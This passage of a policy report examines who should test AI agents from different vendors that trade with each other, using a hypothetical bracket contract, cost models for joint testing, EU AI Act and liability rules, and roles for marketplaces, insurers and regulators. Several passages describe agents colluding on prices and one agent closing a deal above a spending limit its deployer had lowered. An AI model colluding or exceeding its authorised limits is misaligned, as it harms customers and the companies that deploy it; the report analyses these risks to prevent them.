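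The vendor can use the same calculation to decide when to retest. Agent C becomes a better choice than A when manipulative sellers make up about 21% of the market, so the vendor could order a retest at 15%. A new tactic should trigger a retest immediately, because the old test did not measure how often the agents fail against it.

Parts of this process already exist. The UK AI Security Institute worked with the Bank of England on monitoring MCP tools, and the institute's *How are AI Agents used?* presents a dashboard of monthly installations. Outside commerce, KataGo's developers carried out much of the process when they added positions from a published attack to the program's training, and researchers then attacked the updated version. None of the field studies of language-model agents describes a routine for turning incidents into test partners, updating the prior from observed frequencies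 and retesting after a shift. Some companies may do this privately, but there seems to be no public example for agents that trade across company boundaries.

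## Who should test combinations that no single vendor controls

Companies may not turn shared incidents into tests, partly because nobody is clearly responsible for doing so. When agents from two vendors cause a loss together, each vendor may be able to show that its own agent passed every test.

### One ruinous contract

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent meets a bracket maker's sales agent on a marketplace. The agents come from different vendors and run on different models. The manufacturer needs 5,000 brackets. The sales agent offers €1.70 per bracket instead of €2 in return for "a volume commitment of 60,000 over twelve months", and the purchasing agent accepts. In tests by the purchasing agent's vendor, sellers used such phrases to mean a rough forecast, while in tests by the sales agent's vendor, every buyer took them as a binding order.

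The €10,000 spending cap doesn't stop the deal because it limits payments but not commitments, and the first delivery costs only €8,500. The manufacturer now owes €93,500, more than it earns in a year, for another 55,000 brackets it cannot use. The seller has acted honestly and has already bought €33,000 worth of steel to make them, so if an arbitrator cancels the contract, part of the loss moves to the seller.

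| Party | Could it have tested the pair? | What it knew | How it could have prevented the loss | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Only with stand-ins for the finished agents | Their model's weaknesses | Train the model to ask about unclear terms | Little, beyond reputation |
| Agent vendors | Yes, if the other vendor gave access | Their own agent's design and tests | Make the agent restate the full quantity and price | Some customers, and whatever the contract assigns to them |
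| Manufacturer | Hardly | That it needed only 5,000 brackets | Require approval for large commitments | Up to €93,500 |
| Seller | Hardly | That it treated the order as binding | Ask a person at the buyer to confirm | The steel, if the contract fails |
| Marketplace | Yes | Messages from earlier deals | Define "commitment", or delay large contracts | Fees and members |
| Protocol body | Not every pair | The message format | Add a field for binding quantities | Almost nothing |
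| Regulator | Only with legal powers and access | Reported incidents, if any | Require tests or publish reference agents | Almost nothing |

The manufacturer knew the decisive fact but had no access to the sales agent before the deal. The vendors could have tested more widely, but neither knew how the other's agent used the phrase. Only the marketplace dealt with both agents, and it could have run them together without asking a competitor for help.

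Preventing this loss would also have been cheaper than finding it in a test. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before either side commits, followed by a cooling-off period in which a person can cancel. A statement such as "60,000 brackets, €102,000, binding" would have been hard to mistake for a forecast. The marketplace is probably what lawyers call the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can avoid a loss for the least money, because it could write both rules once for all its members.

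A deployer's own limits can fail too. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that this was a mistake, and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. In practice, the company's remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. A vendor could have found this flaw without any other vendor's agent, by changing the limit halfway through a test.

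### Why each party may test too little

Suppose fifty manufacturers use the purchasing agent, and contracts like this one cost everyone involved a total of €180,000 a year. A yearly round of joint tests would prevent them and cost €60,000, so it is clearly worth running. But each party compares the cost only with its own share of the loss. If s is that share, L is the total loss and c is the cost of the tests, a party will pay for the tests alone only if

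sL > c.

Suppose each of the two vendors bears 10% of the loss through refunds and lost customers, the marketplace bears 15%, and the manufacturers bear the rest. The tests are then worth €18,000 to each vendor, €27,000 to the marketplace and €2,340 to each manufacturer, so none of them will pay the €60,000 cost alone. The tests are worth €63,000 to the vendors and the marketplace together, so those three would gain €3,000 overall by sharing the cost, but each would do better if the other two paid.

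A party that does test will usually stop too early. Suppose each test partner costs c, and testing with n partners leaves an expected loss of D/n. The total cost, cn + D/n, is lowest when one more partner would save only as much as it costs, which happens at

n = √(D/c).

If D is €2 million and c is €200, the best number of partners to test is 100. A vendor that bears only a share s of the loss will choose √(sD/c). With a share of 10%, it stops at about 32 partners, and the combined cost of testing and losses rises from €40,000 to about €69,000. Real losses will not follow this curve exactly, but the vendor will still have a reason to stop early.

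Vendors have other reasons to avoid testing these combinations. As with a shared library of test partners, they may not want rivals to study their agents closely. If a vendor discovers that a popular sales agent misuses the word "commitment", rival vendors benefit from the correction without paying for it. A record of a known failure may also help a customer who later sues. Customers can't easily reward careful vendors, since they rarely see how thorough a test was. Cooperation is still possible. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, although these didn't test their agents negotiating together.

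Finding someone to test for price collusion is harder still, because the companies that could run the test may profit from the collusion. Reid and colleagues note that collusion typically benefits the deploying organisation and harms consumers and the market. A marketplace may also benefit. If it charges 5% of each sale, it earns 6 cents on a bracket sold at €1.20 and almost 10 cents on one sold at €1.95. It will lose some of this gain if high prices drive buyers away, but it has little reason to look for collusion that buyers haven't noticed.

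### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of these duties. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

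An agent that buys brackets is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, and ordinary purchasing is not among them. The same software could become high-risk if a deployer used it to choose between job applicants. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* summarises draft European Commission guidance under which providers of agentic platforms must exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts to avoid the stricter duties.

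Even for high-risk systems, the duties concern the provider's own product and its suppliers. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July amendments, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. These requirements do not apply if the original provider clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Because the disclosure requirement covers only known problems, a vendor that never looked for a failure has nothing to disclose.

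Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose model, tool or component the system uses or integrates. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This would help a vendor test the model inside its own agent, but it seems unlikely to cover a seller's agent that the system first encounters during a negotiation, because the seller supplies brackets, not part of the purchasing agent. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) makes the broader criticism that real AI supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

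Other provisions do mention outside systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to describe how a system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires monitoring after release to analyze such interactions, where relevant. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors from interacting with other systems. A provider might run joint tests to comply, but none of these provisions requires it to test with another vendor's agent.

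The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defects, even without proof of fault. If several parties contributed to the same damage, a claimant can recover from any of them, as Agent Liability EU's *AI liability chain* explains. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. A vendor therefore has some reason to test with likely partners, although the Directive doesn't prescribe any tests.

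The Directive wouldn't help the bracket manufacturer, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, not for purely financial loss. If the agents had agreed on a weaker grade of steel and a shelf had collapsed on a worker, the worker might have had a claim. The manufacturer would have to rely on its contracts and on national law, since the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

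The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It recommends that organisations restrict each agent's tools, record who is accountable for each agent, and check after release that the agent still works as expected. It warns that several agents working together can produce unpredictable outcomes that spread through a system, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test with another vendor's agents.

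The US initiative is less developed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. NIST has asked companies for information on agent security, with threats involving several agents as a separate topic, and one of NIST's centres is working on how agents can prove their identity and authority. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and the initiative has so far created no legal or contractual duty to test.

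Reid and colleagues go further, but they write as analysts and make no policy recommendations. Under singular governance, one organisation can apply all the controls itself, including tests of the whole system. Under federated governance, the members have to agree to joint tests, and this is the only tier in which Reid and colleagues propose making them compulsory. In an open environment, a deployer can protect its own agent and join efforts to build public infrastructure, but nobody has the authority to make strangers take part.

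Researchers, AI developers and officials from 13 countries contributed to a statement of AI safety research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The statement also divides up the work for systems with several agents. Agent developers should analyse how errors could spread, and deployers should test for behaviour that emerges between agents, even when each agent has been judged safe alone. Responsibility for tests across deployments that share models or tools is shared. This guidance is not binding, and it gives much of the work to deployers, who often have the least access to other companies' agents. It also doesn't settle who pays for the shared tests, which is the problem the €60,000 test illustrates.

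### Vendors test alone against reference agents

A regulator could publish reference agents and require each vendor to test against them separately. This suits vendors that keep their designs secret, and Li and colleagues developed their theory for markets where regulators have no right to approve designs in advance. It also takes far fewer tests than pairing vendors with each other. Li and colleagues note that as many as 26 companies have held permits to test automated vehicles on California's public roads. Testing every pair of 26 companies would take 325 joint exercises, compared with 26 separate ones against the regulator's agents.

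Updates strengthen the case because, as Li and colleagues point out, one update can change two million cars overnight. A vendor could repeat the reference tests before releasing such an update, without waiting for 25 competitors to take part.

In the bracket case, the regulator's test would have exposed the purchasing agent's mistake if the reference set had included a seller that treats a volume commitment as binding. If none of the reference agents ever offered such a commitment, both agents could have passed. The regulator therefore has to know which misunderstandings matter, which is easier in a marketplace with defined fields than among agents that exchange free text.

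### Marketplaces require joint tests for entry

A marketplace can test the actual agents and refuse entry to those that fail. It can also change its own rules when a test reveals an ambiguity. In the bracket case, it might have run the two agents through a few large orders and seen them record different quantities.

The number of combinations is a practical problem. Fifty buyers and forty suppliers make 2,000 pairs, and fifty pairs need retesting each time a supplier updates its agent. The marketplace could run fewer tests by grouping agents that share a design and a model, though differences in instructions might matter too. Reid and colleagues add that members who build on different vendors' frameworks may be unable to use the same testing infrastructure.

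Competition between marketplaces is a more serious difficulty, because a supplier that faces expensive tests on one marketplace can move to one that requires less testing. The stricter marketplace might attract careful buyers, but only if they can tell that its tests are better. A marketplace also has little reason to test for collusion that raises its own fees. An outside body would therefore need to set minimum tests and check for harms to customers.

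### Deployers treat every partner as hostile

*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), the Australian government's summary of the Gradient Institute report, advises organisations whose agents connect to anonymous services or agents to assume that these may attack, manipulate or be incompatible with them. Deployers should also limit what the agent can access. The manufacturer can do this immediately without any seller's cooperation, and has a strong incentive to do so because it bears the loss first.

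This approach would have prevented the bracket loss if the manufacturer had limited total commitments as well as payments. Any contract above €10,000 would then have gone to a person, who would have known that the company needed only 5,000 brackets. The manufacturer could test the limit with a simple script that tries to order 60,000 brackets.

A small manufacturer can't examine an agent as thoroughly as its vendor can, and if fifty manufacturers each hire a security tester, they will pay for much the same work fifty times. Manufacturers that set tight limits also lose deals, and those limits can't stop sellers from matching one another's prices. Deployers should still set their own limits, but doing so can't replace everyone else's tests.

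### Certifiers and insurers set conditions

A certifier can test an agent once on behalf of many customers, with access that no single customer could get. An insurer can add an incentive by charging less for agents that pass. It also sees claims from many companies, so it might notice that several buyers have signed the same kind of bad contract. American fire insurers set a precedent in the 1890s, when they helped fund the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1, which Reid and colleagues cite for several of their controls.

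A certificate is only as useful as the tests behind it. A certifier that vendors choose and pay may lose business if it is strict. If the certifier tests each agent alone, two certified agents can still misunderstand each other. For the bracket market, a certificate would have to state which partners the agent was tested with, and the insurer would have to ask for tests with other vendors' agents.

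Insurers also have little history to base prices on, and losses from AI agents may not be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €90,000. It expects claims of €900,000 a year. If the losses are independent, it will usually pay about ten claims and very rarely more than twenty. If all the deployers use the same model and one flaw affects them together, the average is still €900,000, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay €90 million. It may cap its payments or exclude such losses, which would leave deployers with little or no cover for a shared failure.

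### Liability after harm

Lawmakers could instead let vendors choose their own tests and make them pay for the harm their agents cause. The people who know the agents best would then decide what to test, and they could change the tests as soon as they learned of a new risk. No official would have to predict that the word "commitment" will cause trouble. If vendors bore the full cost of such failures, they would have a reason to run every test worth its price.

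In practice, vendors would bear only part of the loss. The customer has to notice it, find a company that can pay, and show which agent caused it, which is hard when each company logs only its own side. Suppose customers notice half of their losses and can prove a vendor's responsibility for a third of those. The vendor then expects to pay for one-sixth of the harm. In the earlier example with 100 worthwhile test partners, it would stop testing after about 41. Contracts that limit the vendor's liability would reduce that number further.

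Signed logs would make claims easier to prove. A court could treat the lack of a joint test as evidence of carelessness if such tests were normal in the industry, so liability works better once some other arrangement has set a standard for testing. Liability alone would also come too late if the manufacturer had already gone bankrupt.

### A division of duties for the bracket market

On a marketplace, the operator seems best placed to organise joint tests, because it deals with both sides and controls entry. It could recover the €60,000 through a fee on every member, so no one would benefit without paying. The example has 2,000 possible pairs of buyers and suppliers, so the cost would be €30 per pair. Vendors would test each update against reference agents before sending it to customers, and manufacturers would limit their own commitments. An outside body would test for collusion, because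 neither the members nor the operator can be relied on to look for it.

The EU could support joint testing without changing the AI Act. Article 25 lets the Commission's AI Office publish voluntary contract terms for companies that supply parts of high-risk systems. Marketplaces could adapt those terms into a clause that requires members to provide their agents for joint tests and protects their trade secrets.

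In an open market, nobody can charge every participant or refuse entry. Deployers can still limit their losses, and vendors can use reference agents if somebody publishes them. But the benefits of a good reference set would be spread across thousands of companies, so private firms will probably spend too little on it. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with agent identity. They compare it with website security certificates, which became nearly universal after the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing them for free. They suggest that a government-funded standards body could do the same for agent identity, but none has taken on the task. Public money could also pay for reference agents, and a government could start with one narrow market where incidents have already shown what to test.
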